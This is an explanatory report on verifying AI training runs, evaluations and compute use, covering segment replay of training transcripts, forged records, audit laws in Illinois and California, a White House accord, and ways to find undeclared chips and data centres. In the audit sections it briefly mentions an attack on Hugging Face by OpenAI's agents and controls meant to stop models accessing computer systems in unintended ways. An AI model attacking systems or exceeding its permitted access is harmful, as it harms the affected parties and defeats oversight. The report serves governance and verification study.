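The method for checking a training record comes from Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla was a large language model from DeepMind). The aim was to let a government check what a company or another state had trained without seeing its data or parameters. The developer keeps a "training transcript", which contains:

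- the data, in the order in which the model processed it
- the hyperparameters, which are settings such as how far each training step moves the parameters
- the random seed, a number from which the software generates the model's starting parameters and its other random choices
- a series of checkpoints.

For run A1, the check would go like this:

1. Before training, the developer deposits hashes of the hyperparameters, the seed and every batch of data. The batch hashes serve as fingerprints of the data.
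2. During training, the developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals and deposits their hashes too. The training between two neighbouring checkpoints is one segment.
3. After the run, the auditor picks segments at random.
4. For each one, the developer loads the first checkpoint, the data and the hyperparameters onto a trusted cluster with no outside connection. The cluster confirms that they match the deposited hashes.
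5. The cluster repeats the training in that segment and compares the result with the second checkpoint.
6. The auditor learns whether the segment passed, but doesn't see the data or the parameters.

Repeating all of A1 would take 1.8 million chip-days, as much computing as the original. The idea of repeating only some segments came from Proof-of-Learning, a method other researchers published in 2021 for showing who trained a model.

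If the sampled segments pass, the auditor can calculate the run's compute from the parameters and tokens in the transcript. Software on the trusted cluster can also search the data for prohibited material or calculate what share of the steps used reinforcement learning. The last checkpoint of run A1 should have the same hash as the checkpoint that run B1, in country B, started from. If the hashes differ, either training is missing between the two records or one record describes a different model.

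### Comparing results within a tolerance

Faithfully repeating a training run rarely produces exactly the same parameters. Chips round every result, and they may add the same numbers in a different order each time. For example, when results are rounded to three significant figures, (1.00 + 0.004) + 0.004 gives 1.00, because each small addition is lost to rounding, while 1.00 + (0.004 + 0.004) gives 1.01. Over many training steps, such differences make the parameters of two repetitions gradually diverge.

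The auditor therefore accepts any result close enough to the recorded checkpoint:

‖recorded parameters − repeated parameters‖ < ε

The left side is the distance between the two sets of parameters. To calculate it, the cluster squares the difference for each parameter, adds up the squares and takes the square root. The tolerance, ε, depends on how much the hardware's results vary and how many steps the segment contains.

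The auditor could set the tolerance by repeating one segment several times and measuring how far apart the results are. Suppose the results fall within 0.2 of each other and the parameters move a distance of 10 during the segment. A tolerance of 0.5 would leave the developer little room to hide different training. With a tolerance of 12, the developer could pass by submitting the first checkpoint in place of the second.

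Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), tried to eliminate the differences. They trained at a higher precision than the model needed, rounded the intermediate results and recorded which way to round close cases. Three types of Nvidia chip then produced identical parameters, so an auditor could just compare hashes. But the larger of their two models, a version of GPT-2, had 117 million parameters, about 1/3,400 of the 400 billion in A1's record.

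### How many segments to check

Suppose that 1 per cent of a record's segments are false and the auditor checks 300 at random. Each choice has a 99 per cent chance of being an honest segment, so the chance of meeting at least one false segment is:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

This result depends heavily on the share of false segments and hardly at all on the length of the run. If only 0.1 per cent are false, 300 checks have a 26 per cent chance of finding one, and the auditor would need about 3,000 checks to get back to 95 per cent. The auditor also has to recognise a false segment. If 1 per cent are false and the comparison misses half of the false segments it checks, 300 checks have a 78 per cent chance of exposing at least one.

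The resources an audit needs depend on how long the segments are. A checkpoint of A1's model takes up about 4.8 terabytes, at 12 bytes per parameter, if it includes the running averages that the software needs to resume training. The table is for an auditor with a trusted cluster of 1,000 chips of the kind used for A1, working at the same speed.

| Segments in the record | Storage for checkpoints | Share of training repeated in 300 checks | Time on the trusted cluster |
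|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.8 petabytes | 30% | 540 days |
| 10,000 | 48 petabytes | 3% | 54 days |
| 100,000 | 480 petabytes | 0.3% | 5.4 days |

Shorter segments make the audit faster, but the developer has to store far more checkpoints until the auditor arrives. Shavit expects developers to accept an overhead of 1 per cent much more readily than one of 20 per cent, which probably rules out the first row.

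Random checks give good evidence about how much training a developer did, but they could easily miss a small addition to the data. A few thousand documents about making a pathogen would fit in far less than 1 per cent of A1's segments. Searching the declared data wouldn't find them either, because a developer hiding them would have left them out of the declaration.

### Forged records

A developer might also train a prohibited model, then forge a whole transcript that appears to lead to the same parameters. By 2023, researchers had made forgeries that passed the original Proof-of-Learning check. A government auditor would face a harder problem, because the developer knows the true history and might spend more on the forgery than it spent on the training.

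Some forgeries are easy to prevent. A developer could report one long training run as several short ones by claiming that each started from scratch, when it actually started from the parameters the previous one produced. If every new model must start from parameters generated by a short seed, the auditor can regenerate them and see that they don't match the ones the developer used. Depositing hashes of the data before training also helps, because the developer can't yet know which parameters its false history will have to reach.

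That protection is weaker for reinforcement learning, because the developer can't deposit hashes of data the model hasn't generated yet. This is a serious gap now that developers do more of their training this way.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud tested a further check in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). A model temporarily does unusually well on data it has just been trained on, so if a checkpoint does no better on the data declared for its latest segment of training than on other text, the developer probably used something else. Together with a check on the random seed, this check caught all the attacks then known from research on Proof-of-Learning. However, the models tested were much smaller than frontier models, and two years later Baker and colleagues still listed data and code designed to fool partial repetition as an open problem.

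Auditors have an advantage because the developer has to commit to its transcript without knowing which tests they will use. Shavit suggests that auditors keep some methods secret, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does when it looks for nuclear activity. This might deter a developer that would cheat only if it expected to get away with it.

A transcript could also be internally consistent but misdescribe what the chips did. Under the 2023 proposal, software on each chip would therefore, at random moments, record a hash of the part of the model in the chip's memory. The developer would then have to produce a transcript in which training passes through those exact parameters. Chip makers would have to build in this logging, and hundreds of thousands of chips sold by 2023 lacked some of the security features it needs.

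### Tying the record to the deployed model

After checking the record, the auditor has to confirm that the developer's customers use the model described in it. If the company deploys the final checkpoint unchanged, the deployed file and the checkpoint have the same hash. If the company compresses the model first, the trusted cluster can repeat the compression and hash the result. Any later training needs its own transcript.

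The auditor then knows which file the company says it uses, but not which one runs the public service. A secure processor could sign a statement identifying the file. Without such a processor, the auditor could send the same prompts to the public service and to the recorded model, then compare the answers. The auditor would need the company's hidden instructions and filters as well as the parameters, because they also affect the answers. The same model can give different answers to the same prompt, and Baker and colleagues outline ways to control that variation. The auditor would need to repeat the comparison without warning, since a company can replace a model within minutes.

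### Proving that an evaluation used the stated model

To confirm that a test score belongs to the model, the auditor has to establish that the testers used the stated checkpoint, ran the stated test and reported all the results. A correct training record doesn't prove any of this.

The most direct method is to rerun the test under the auditor's control. The developer loads the final checkpoint from the verified transcript onto the trusted cluster, which confirms the hash and runs the agreed benchmarks, as Shavit proposes. The questions, harness and settings also need hashes. A secure processor can replace the trusted cluster.

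Neither method prevents a developer from running a test many times and reporting only the score it likes. Suppose a model completes a cyberattack in 30 per cent of its runs. In any batch of ten runs, it has about a 15 per cent chance of succeeding at most once. If the developer runs five batches, it has a 55 per cent chance of getting at least one such batch, which it could report as a success rate of 10 per cent or less. To prevent this, the developer should register the number of runs beforehand, and the cluster should log every run, including any that the developer cancels.

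If the developer has already run a test on its own machines, the auditor can repeat a random sample of the tasks. If the developer reported that the model solved 20 of 200 tasks, the model should solve about 5 in a sample of 50. If it solved 15, chance would be a very unlikely explanation, and the auditor would check whether the two runs used different checkpoints, safeguards or token budgets.

These checks can prove that a test took place exactly as the developer described, but the test may still be weak. A verified score below an agreed limit doesn't establish that the model is safe, because someone still has to show that the test measures the danger.

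### Auditing how companies divide their compute

Checks on single runs leave out most of what a company does with its chips. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that frontier developers regularly report how they divide all their compute. Lifland wrote the proposal for the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI development. Its example categories are:

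- AI research and development
- safety research and development
- external inference, which means running models for customers.

Outside auditors would verify the reports, ideally with government support. Lifland would like companies to publish the figures but considers verification more important.

The auditors would check that the company divides the compute they can see in the way it claims. They would also search for undeclared activity on compute they can't see.

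An invented example shows how the first task might work. A company has 100,000 chips, which gives it 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. It reports using 30 million of these for external inference, on a model with 100 billion active parameters. Each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. If the chips run at 10 per cent of peak while answering customers, they should process about 54 trillion tokens in the reported time. But the company's billing records show only 30 trillion, so about 13 million chip-hours are unexplained. At 40 per cent of peak, those chip-hours would be enough for a training run of 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly twice the EU's threshold.

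The discrepancy might be innocent, because chips running at 5.6 per cent of peak would also explain it. The auditor would need to measure the chips' actual speed. Estimating how efficiently a given cluster should handle a given job is another open problem that Baker and colleagues list.

Lifland presents the disclosures as a first step towards "pacing", which means deliberately delaying the development of more capable AI. A pacing rule might limit AI research to 10 per cent of a company's compute, require officials to approve large training runs, or make a company wait before using a new model for its own research. A company could break any of these rules on compute that nobody was monitoring, so Lifland argues that nearly every pacing rule short of switching the chips off needs these checks.

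The argument also applies to rules that only delay training runs. While a company waits for permission to train, its researchers can keep improving their methods. When training starts, the company can use all those improvements at once, and capability may jump. Before then, other companies or states might steal the unused methods. Limiting the compute available for research would slow the build-up of improvements, but officials can enforce a limit only if they can tell research from other work.

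Auditors may find it hardest to distinguish between the categories of work that developers declare. A project that makes a model follow instructions more reliably could count as safety research or as product development, so a company under a research limit has a reason to relabel its work. Inference declared as external may also serve the company's own research. Lifland acknowledges that a company might use a model it sells to the public for this purpose, or buy research help from a competitor's model, and the auditors would have to rule out both.

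Percentages can mislead too. If a company cuts AI research from 40 to 25 per cent of its chips while its total grows from 400,000 to 800,000, the number of chips used for research rises from 160,000 to 200,000. The disclosures should therefore give amounts as well as shares, though the public version could perhaps delay or round the amounts to protect the company's plans.

A government could use the same figures to check training declarations without slowing anyone down, which may give people who oppose pacing a reason to support its first step. Lifland has only medium confidence in the argument and wouldn't be surprised if it missed something important.

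### Audit duties in Illinois, California and the White House accord

No law yet requires an auditor to repeat segments of a training run. The new audit duties mostly concern whether companies follow their own safety procedures, and the first statutory audits are more than a year away.

| Measure | Who does the checking | What they check | Force | Main date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Independent third party, every year | Whether the developer follows its own published protocols | State law | Audits from 1 January 2028 |
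| California SB 813 | Organisations that the state certifies | Compliance with state law | State law | Certification by 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors on a state registry | Sets standards for the auditors themselves | State law | Signed 9 September 2026 |
| White House accord | Company's own team, external auditor and board committee | Whether the company's controls work as intended | Voluntary | Auditor by 31 December 2026 |

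Illinois has the clearest audit requirement. Its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. California and New York already required large developers to publish safety frameworks, but Illinois went further by requiring them to hire an independent auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* reports that the act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audit requirement follows a year later.

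In September, California's governor signed two bills about auditors. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to certify independent organisations that can test frontier models, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*. AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors, with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reported. An Illinois developer might choose an organisation that California has certified, although the two states wrote their laws separately.

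President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers of control. Each company monitors its models during training and deployment, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An external auditor or evaluator then checks the monitoring again, and an independent committee of the company's board oversees the process.

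The accord carries no penalties and assigns no federal agency to supervise it, according to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*. The accord also doesn't name the auditors or set technical standards for their tests.

On 3 December the administration met the companies to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* quotes a White House statement in which the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026. They also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. By the same date, each company "will aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance. The auditors could therefore start a month before the standards are ready. That might let them influence the standards, but they would have little to measure the companies against at first.

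### Independence, scope and access

In Illinois and under the accord, the developer hires its own auditor. Public companies also hire their financial auditors, but those auditors must follow professional rules and, in many countries, answer to a regulator that can punish them. California's certification and registry could provide some of that supervision for auditors of AI developers.

An auditor can depend on a developer's models as well as its money. *California is deciding who may verify AI* reports that METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents used about $400,000 in AI model credits, which OpenAI provided free. The investigators used those credits on a model from the same family as one involved in the attack. The arrangement isn't evidence that METR softened its findings, but a fault shared by both models could have affected the investigation as well as the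 attack. Auditors could reduce that risk by using another company's model and having people check the most important findings.

The Illinois audit also has a narrow scope. Its purpose, according to the law firm Akerman, is to check whether developers follow their stated protocols. A developer could pass because it promised very little, or fail because it missed a step in a demanding framework. The framework does have to cover outside evaluations, cybersecurity and the risks of using models internally, according to the bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. An audit might therefore confirm that a promised evaluation took place, even if nobody repeated it.

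Audits under the accord would be more ambitious, because an auditor would have to judge whether the controls work. For instance, one control is meant to stop models from accessing computer systems in unintended ways. To test it, an auditor might need the developer's monitoring logs and permission to set traps for the model. Illinois sets rules on auditors' access by statute, whereas the accord leaves companies and their auditors to negotiate access themselves.

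Illinois will also have other records to compare with the audits. Large developers must send the state's emergency management agency regular summaries of the risks from internal use, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). They must also report critical safety incidents to the agency and the attorney general within 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If an auditor found that a developer's incident procedures worked perfectly in a year when the developer filed five reports late, officials would have reason to question the audit. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* lists confidential reporting channels and whistleblower protection among the act's other provisions, and these give staff a way to contradict a false audit.

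### Whether a foreign government could rely on an audit

A foreign government could use an Illinois audit as evidence that a developer had followed its own framework, if the government could read enough of the report. It couldn't use the audit to confirm that run A1 took 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, because the auditor has no duty to check that figure. An audit under the accord would be even less useful, because the auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board, and a foreign government might see only what the company chose to show it.

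An audit meant for a joint record would need to state the hash of the checkpoint, the number of segments the auditor repeated, the tolerance, and who chose and paid the auditor. It should also list every record the developer refused to provide. With those details, an official abroad could judge how much the auditor had checked. Officials would also need a way to question the auditor directly, and to know who would punish a false report.

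Financial regulators have found it hard to get that kind of assurance across borders. In 2002 the US Congress created a board to inspect the firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges, including firms abroad. The board didn't get full access to audit firms in mainland China and Hong Kong until 2022, after Congress threatened to remove Chinese companies from the exchanges. Few governments could put that much pressure on an American AI developer, so most would have to negotiate access to the auditor's work before agreeing to accept its reports.

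## Looking for compute and training that were not declared

Officials also have to look for undeclared work, both in the data centres they know about and in any that nobody has reported, because audits of declared work can't show whether a joint record is complete.

### Balancing a year of chip-hours

Suppose a company has 100,000 chips of the kind used for run A1. A year has 8,760 hours, so the fleet has 876 million chip-hours to use. The regular disclosures that Lifland proposes would give officials figures like these:

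| Declared use | Chip-hours (millions) | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 220 | 2% |
| Experiments | 180 | 5% |
| Serving customers | 350 | 10% |
| Repairs and idle time | 80 | 20% |
| Total | 830 | |

That leaves 46 million chip-hours, or 5.3 per cent, unexplained. If the chips worked as fast as they did in run A1, the missing hours could have produced:

9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.40 × 3,600 ≈ 1.43 × 10¹⁸ useful FLOP per chip-hour

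46 million × 1.43 × 10¹⁸ ≈ 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is more than six times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and slightly more than the whole of run A1. A small percentage matters because the threshold is fixed while fleets keep growing. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 7 million chip-hours, or 0.8 per cent of this fleet's annual chip-hours. For a company with a million chips, it would be 0.08 per cent.

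The gap still isn't proof of a hidden run. If 10,500 of the chips arrived on 1 July instead of 1 January, the fleet had 46 million fewer chip-hours than the calculation assumes. Faults could also explain the gap. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) report in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* that Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 chips was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days. If each interruption had stopped the whole cluster for ten minutes, it would have lost 5.4 per cent of its time. A company that logged only its longer breakdowns could therefore have a gap of this size without hiding anything.

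If all four figures in the table are too low by their full margins of error, the true total is 64 million chip-hours higher, which more than covers the gap. If the errors are independent, the combined margin is about 40 million, slightly less than the gap. Most of the uncertainty is in the figure for serving customers. If auditors measured that figure to within 3 per cent, even the worst case would explain only 40 million chip-hours, and the company would have to account for the rest.

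Officials could also ask when and where the missing hours occurred. A gap of 46 million chip-hours could mean that every chip was unaccounted for during 76 minutes of each day, which looks like poor record-keeping. It could also mean that 21,300 chips at one site were unaccounted for during the same 90 days, which looks much more like a training run. Officials can't tell which happened from an annual total, so the joint record should hold balances for each site and each week.

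Baker and colleagues suggest increasingly burdensome responses to ambiguous results. Officials would first ask for clarification, then investigate the particular site, then demand more intrusive checks. They would consider pausing a cluster or imposing partial penalties only after those steps.

### Power, networks and site visits

Officials can check the company's explanation against evidence that is harder for it to alter, such as electricity bills. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, describes "power accounting", in which inspectors compare a data centre's actual power draw with what its declared chips should draw. A large excess suggests undeclared chips. The same records can help show whether chips were idle when the company says they were.

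A fleet of 100,000 H100 chips needs roughly 130 megawatts, so 5.3 per cent of it would use about 7 megawatts. A meter for the whole building would not separate this from the power used for cooling, which might be several megawatts higher in a hot week than in a cold one. Even a precise meter would show only that the chips were busy, not what they were running. Scher and Thiergart add that the method works poorly where a site has chips of different ages or runs AI alongside other computing.

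Some researchers hope to recognise training from its pattern of power use or network traffic, which would protect secrets because inspectors wouldn't need to see any code. But MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the same work warns that it is hard to make these indirect measurements reliable against someone trying to defeat them. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit that advocates an international halt to the development of more advanced AI.) Inspectors would do better if they could review the code once, measure the chips' power draw while it ran, and later check that the pattern stayed the same. Harmless software updates could also change the pattern, so this method would produce false alarms.

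Another option is to limit the traffic between chips. Training needs far more of it than answering text questions does, so a data centre could hinder training by dividing its chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between them. Inspectors could check the cables and network equipment, install cameras and leave. Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the most promising methods if governments need verification soon. But it would obstruct some legitimate work, such as generating video, and new training methods might need little enough traffic to work within the limit.

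*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes putting hashing devices, like those in the Oxford proposal, on every wire between a cluster and the outside world, so that an auditor could later demand the data behind any hash. This is meant to stop anyone from secretly sending out the results of undeclared work through those wires. The devices wouldn't detect undeclared work while its results stayed inside the cluster, and they can record only traffic on the wires they are attached to.

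Site visits are the simplest way to check how many chips a company has. Inspectors can count them, compare serial numbers with a registry and attach seals that show whether anyone has moved a server. But a visit in December reveals little about how the company used the chips in June. Inspectors may also raise false alarms over spare parts and borrowed equipment that don't match the paperwork.

### What employees know

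Employees can explain things that no meter measures, such as why a large job appears in the schedule without a project name. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes putting American and Chinese inspectors inside frontier companies, where they would have broad physical access and could read internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. This needs no new technology and would probably reveal far more than power meters could. But the inspectors would see nearly all the secrets that enclaves and joint computation are meant to protect, so governments would agree to it only if they were very worried about AI.

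Interviews and whistleblower programmes are less intrusive. Scher and Thiergart expect them to be effective and note strong precedents in other fields. The UN Scientific Advisory Board also wants protection for employees who can vouch for their employers' claims, so staff could help clear a company as well as accuse it.

Staff reports are most likely to miss a project that few people know about. A training run on tens of thousands of chips needs engineers, technicians and managers, any of whom might talk. Baker and colleagues doubt that methods based on staff would work for small projects, because few people would be involved. Reports can also be wrong. An unexplained job on 5,000 chips may belong to a confidential customer, so officials should check an engineer's report of it against the logs before they accuse anyone.

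### How nuclear inspectors account for material

The closest precedent for the compute balance is nuclear material accounting. States that accept the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) declare how much nuclear material each facility holds and report what enters and leaves. For each period, the agency checks this sum:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

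Inspectors provide some independent check on the declared numbers by comparing the facility's records with the state's reports, counting and weighing items, and taking samples for analysis. Between visits, seals and cameras help show whether anyone has moved the material.

The answer is rarely exactly zero, because measurements of powders and liquids are imprecise. In 2003 Japan acknowledged that its Tokai reprocessing plant had measured 206 kilograms less plutonium than expected since 1977. The gap was only about 3 per cent of the plutonium involved, but it was equivalent to about 25 bombs, since the IAEA treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for one. Officials later attributed most of it to plutonium in waste, radioactive decay and overestimates of how much the spent fuel had contained. As with the missing chip-hours, the gap was a small percentage but an alarming amount, and its causes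 were mostly innocent.

Accounting can also be correct for every declared site and still miss a secret one. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq, which had accepted safeguards, had been running a weapons programme that it had not declared. The IAEA now distinguishes between checking that a declaration is correct and checking that it is complete. Under the Additional Protocol, an agreement open to states since 1997, inspectors can visit more places at short notice and take samples from the surroundings. The agency also studies satellite images and trade data. Baker and colleagues adapted their framework for AI from one that the IAEA uses.

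Chips should be easier to count than plutonium because they are separate objects with serial numbers, so inspectors can get an exact total. It is harder to check how the chips were used. Inspectors can measure plutonium for as long as it stays in a tank, but they can't measure a chip-hour after it ends, so they depend on logs and meters that were running at the time.

Nuclear work also leaves physical traces. A cloth wiped across a surface can pick up particles that reveal uranium enrichment, but a chip used to train a prohibited model looks the same as one used to answer customers' questions. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb is fairly stable, while the compute needed for a given AI capability keeps falling.

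### Following chips from the factory

Finding an unknown data centre may be easier if officials start with the chips. A chip registry would record each chip when the factory makes it, then again as it passes to the packaging plant, server manufacturer, distributor and final owner. Buyers would confirm each transfer, since otherwise a seller could claim to have delivered chips that it had kept. The registry would then have its own balance:

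chips made = chips in known data centres + chips in transit or storage + chips scrapped + chips missing

If chips were missing, officials would know that there might be a hidden cluster, but not where to look. The count of missing chips would also include those in forgotten warehouses, those whose paperwork was late, and those that someone threw away without reporting it.

New chips are relatively easy to register because so few companies make them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) say in *How to Catch a GPU* that only three firms make the fast memory these chips need. They believe governments could track every new chip and, if tracking failed, halt production.

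Chips already in use are much harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which it had traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It attributed about 1.1 million of the rest to China and 3.4 million to smaller or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work would identify many of these owners and leave around a million chips unaccounted for. Those chips are probably scattered among many buyers, but if someone assembled a million chips like those in run A1 into a cluster, it could perform 10²⁵ operations in about seven hours.

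Knowing who owns chips isn't enough to locate them, either. Epoch AI has also searched for large data centres using satellite images and public documents such as building permits. By November 2025 it had found sites with an estimated 15 per cent of the AI compute that manufacturers had delivered, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. A larger search would find more, since Epoch AI concentrated on the biggest sites and had no power to demand answers.

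### Evidence from smuggled chips

Chip smuggling shows how well sales and customs records work when buyers have a strong reason to avoid them. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's total compute and 3 per cent of the world's.

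Epoch AI used two methods to reach that figure. The first started from the export side, with indictments and news investigations that alleged almost 300,000 H100-equivalents had been diverted or were missing. Epoch AI adjusted this number for false allegations and undetected smuggling, which gave a median of about 530,000. The second started from the Chinese side and multiplied the estimated number of black-market sellers by the amount each might sell, which gave a median of about 700,000.

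This agreement is somewhat reassuring, but both methods rely on guesses about what nobody saw. In the first, Epoch AI assumed that investigators detect 10 to 80 per cent of smuggled chips, with a central guess of 25 per cent. Most of the allegations also remain unproven in court.

One case resembles a registry check. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023, according to the reporting that Epoch AI used. When Nvidia catalogued the equipment at the company's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. The gap of about 50,000 chips is serious, but Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them went to China.

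The smuggling estimate is best read as a measure of how many chips can go unrecorded, because smuggled chips aren't necessarily in secret data centres and may never have trained a frontier model. One of the buyers in Epoch AI's evidence was a Chinese maker of electrical appliances. The estimate suggests that a registry based only on sales documents would have large gaps.

Customs records also miss chips that never cross a border. The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that China gets around the export controls by using chips through the cloud. Epoch AI left this use out of its estimate and notes that current US rules generally permit it. A joint record would need the cloud companies' customer records as well as the registry. Otherwise, it would attribute the computing to the country where the chips are rather than the country using them.

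### Searching for buildings

Satellites can search a country without its permission. Since most data centres look like warehouses, analysts mainly look for cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten examined how this clue fades as facilities get smaller, measuring size in H100-equivalents:

| Size of facility | Approximate power | Visible cooling | Labelled data centres worldwide above this power |
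|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, unusual for such a small building | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, also common on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | 10,000 to 30,000 |

They cite a test of software that classifies satellite images. The software identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample but missed all four smaller ones. Four is too few to establish a precise limit, and intelligence agencies may have better methods, but the pattern fits the change in cooling equipment. Infrared images may also help, because a data centre's temperature changes little between day and night.

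Electricity companies can look for undeclared data centres among customers whose demand is high and constant, but smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also fit that description. US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency sites with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts. A data centre that generates its own power may not appear in the electricity company's records.

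False alarms could overwhelm inspectors. If a method wrongly flags 5 per cent of compliant sites, screening 1,000 large data centres would lead to about 50 unnecessary investigations, which a well-funded agency could handle. Screening 20,000 smaller ones would lead to about 1,000, perhaps to find one hidden cluster. Governments would probably need a second, independent clue, such as missing chips or a whistleblower's report, before asking for a visit.

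Intelligence agencies can supply some of those clues by following payments, intercepting communications or recruiting sources. A large cluster costs billions of dollars, so it should leave a financial trail, although an ordinary commercial data centre leaves a similar one. Smaller facilities have fewer staff and suppliers, so agencies have less to find.

Teague and colleagues studied the possibility of hiding a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. Power and cooling would be manageable, but maintenance would be a severe problem because technicians in ordinary data centres constantly clean and replace network parts by hand. Once the cluster was running, heat sensors would probably miss it outside shallow, calm water, and underwater microphones would do only slightly better. Analysts would have their best chance of detecting it during construction, when its owner would have to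 build pressure vessels and lay power cables. Perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world are suitable for this job, and they carry tracking equipment. The researchers consider disguised or underground sites on land more likely.

### How feasible the options are

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates dozens of possible measures. These are some of those that bear on undeclared work:

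| Option | Feasibility | Time to design and set up | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry of chip owners and locations | High | Under 1 year | Nobody has a central list of existing chips |
| Inspectors counting chips | High | Under 1 year | Needs access to each site |
| Satellite images | High | Under 1 year | Unlikely to separate AI from other data centres |
| Spies, whistleblowers and interviews | High | Under 1 year | May not be enough to rule out secret work |
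| Joint monitoring of data-centre entrances | High | Under 2 years | Needs permanent access |
| Sensors measuring chip activity | High | 1–3 years | Needs mass production for millions of chips |
| Chips that confirm their location by timed signals | High | 2–4 years | Someone might extract a chip's secret key |
| Operating licences in existing chips' software | Medium | 1–3 years | Very unlikely to withstand a state without other protection |
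| Secure processor and tamper-proof case for each chip or server | Medium | 2–5 years | Both sides must trust the hardware |

An official who read only the ratings could easily misunderstand "high". Scher and Thiergart use it when they know of no major technological obstacle to putting a measure in place, even if the measure might not catch a determined cheat. They give satellite images the top rating, for example, but also write that hoping to detect secret data centres is less reliable than tracking chips. "Medium" means that some innovation is necessary, but fewer than 200 experts could probably manage it in a year.

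The ratings also assume that governments are as determined as the United States was after the 11 September 2001 attacks. Scher and Thiergart call their assumptions very optimistic and say they have low confidence in most of the estimates, which they made quickly in 2024. The table is therefore more useful for choosing where to start than for predicting when a system would be ready. A registry and chip counts are sensible first steps because the other methods work better once officials know how many chips they should be able to find.

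Governments would still have to combine the results for known and unknown sites. Baker and colleagues warn that small violations in different places can add up. If 4 million chip-hours are missing from a declared fleet and a hidden site supplies another 4 million, neither amount alone is enough for 10²⁵ FLOP at the rate in the compute balance, but together they would produce 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

### Cheaper and more distributed training

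All these methods become less useful as developers learn to do more with less compute. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a model that took 10²⁵ FLOP to train would take about 1.1 × 10²⁴ two years later. In the invented fleet, that would be less than 0.8 million chip-hours, or 0.09 per cent of the fleet's chip-hours for the year. No plausible set of logs and meters would be precise enough to detect a gap that small.

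Chips are also becoming more efficient, with about 1.6 times as much computing per watt each year. If both trends continued for two years, a cluster that now needs 100 megawatts could be replaced by one of about 4 megawatts:

100 ÷ (3 × 1.6)² ≈ 4.3

This would take it from well above the size that satellites can reliably find to well below that size. The rates come from past data and may not hold, especially since the estimate for algorithms predates much of the recent growth in reinforcement learning. The newest models may still need enormous clusters, because a developer with more chips can use the same improvements to train a more capable model. Detection through compute should therefore work for longer on the most advanced models of the day than on models at any fixed level of danger.

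Distributed training adds a different problem, because developers can split a training run across several data centres. Google had trained its Gemini models this way by 2024, and researchers have found ways to reduce the traffic between sites. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a 100,000-chip run divided among 20 data centres with 5,000 chips each. Each site would need about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. They think a state could afford this even if the split made training 30 per cent more expensive.

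A search for giant data centres would then miss the run, and officials would have to monitor thousands of smaller sites, which would intrude much more on privacy and commercial secrecy. This is the main reason Scher and Thiergart prefer to track chips. A registry could show that 100,000 chips were missing whether they were in one building or twenty.

Splitting a run also creates more places where it can be discovered. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* proposes challenge inspections, in which one government demands to see a site it suspects. Evidence at one site might lead inspectors to the others. MIRI concludes that these inspections, combined with its other methods, would make it highly unlikely that such an operation could stay secret. This conclusion depends on an ambitious international agreement that MIRI designed and no government has adopted.

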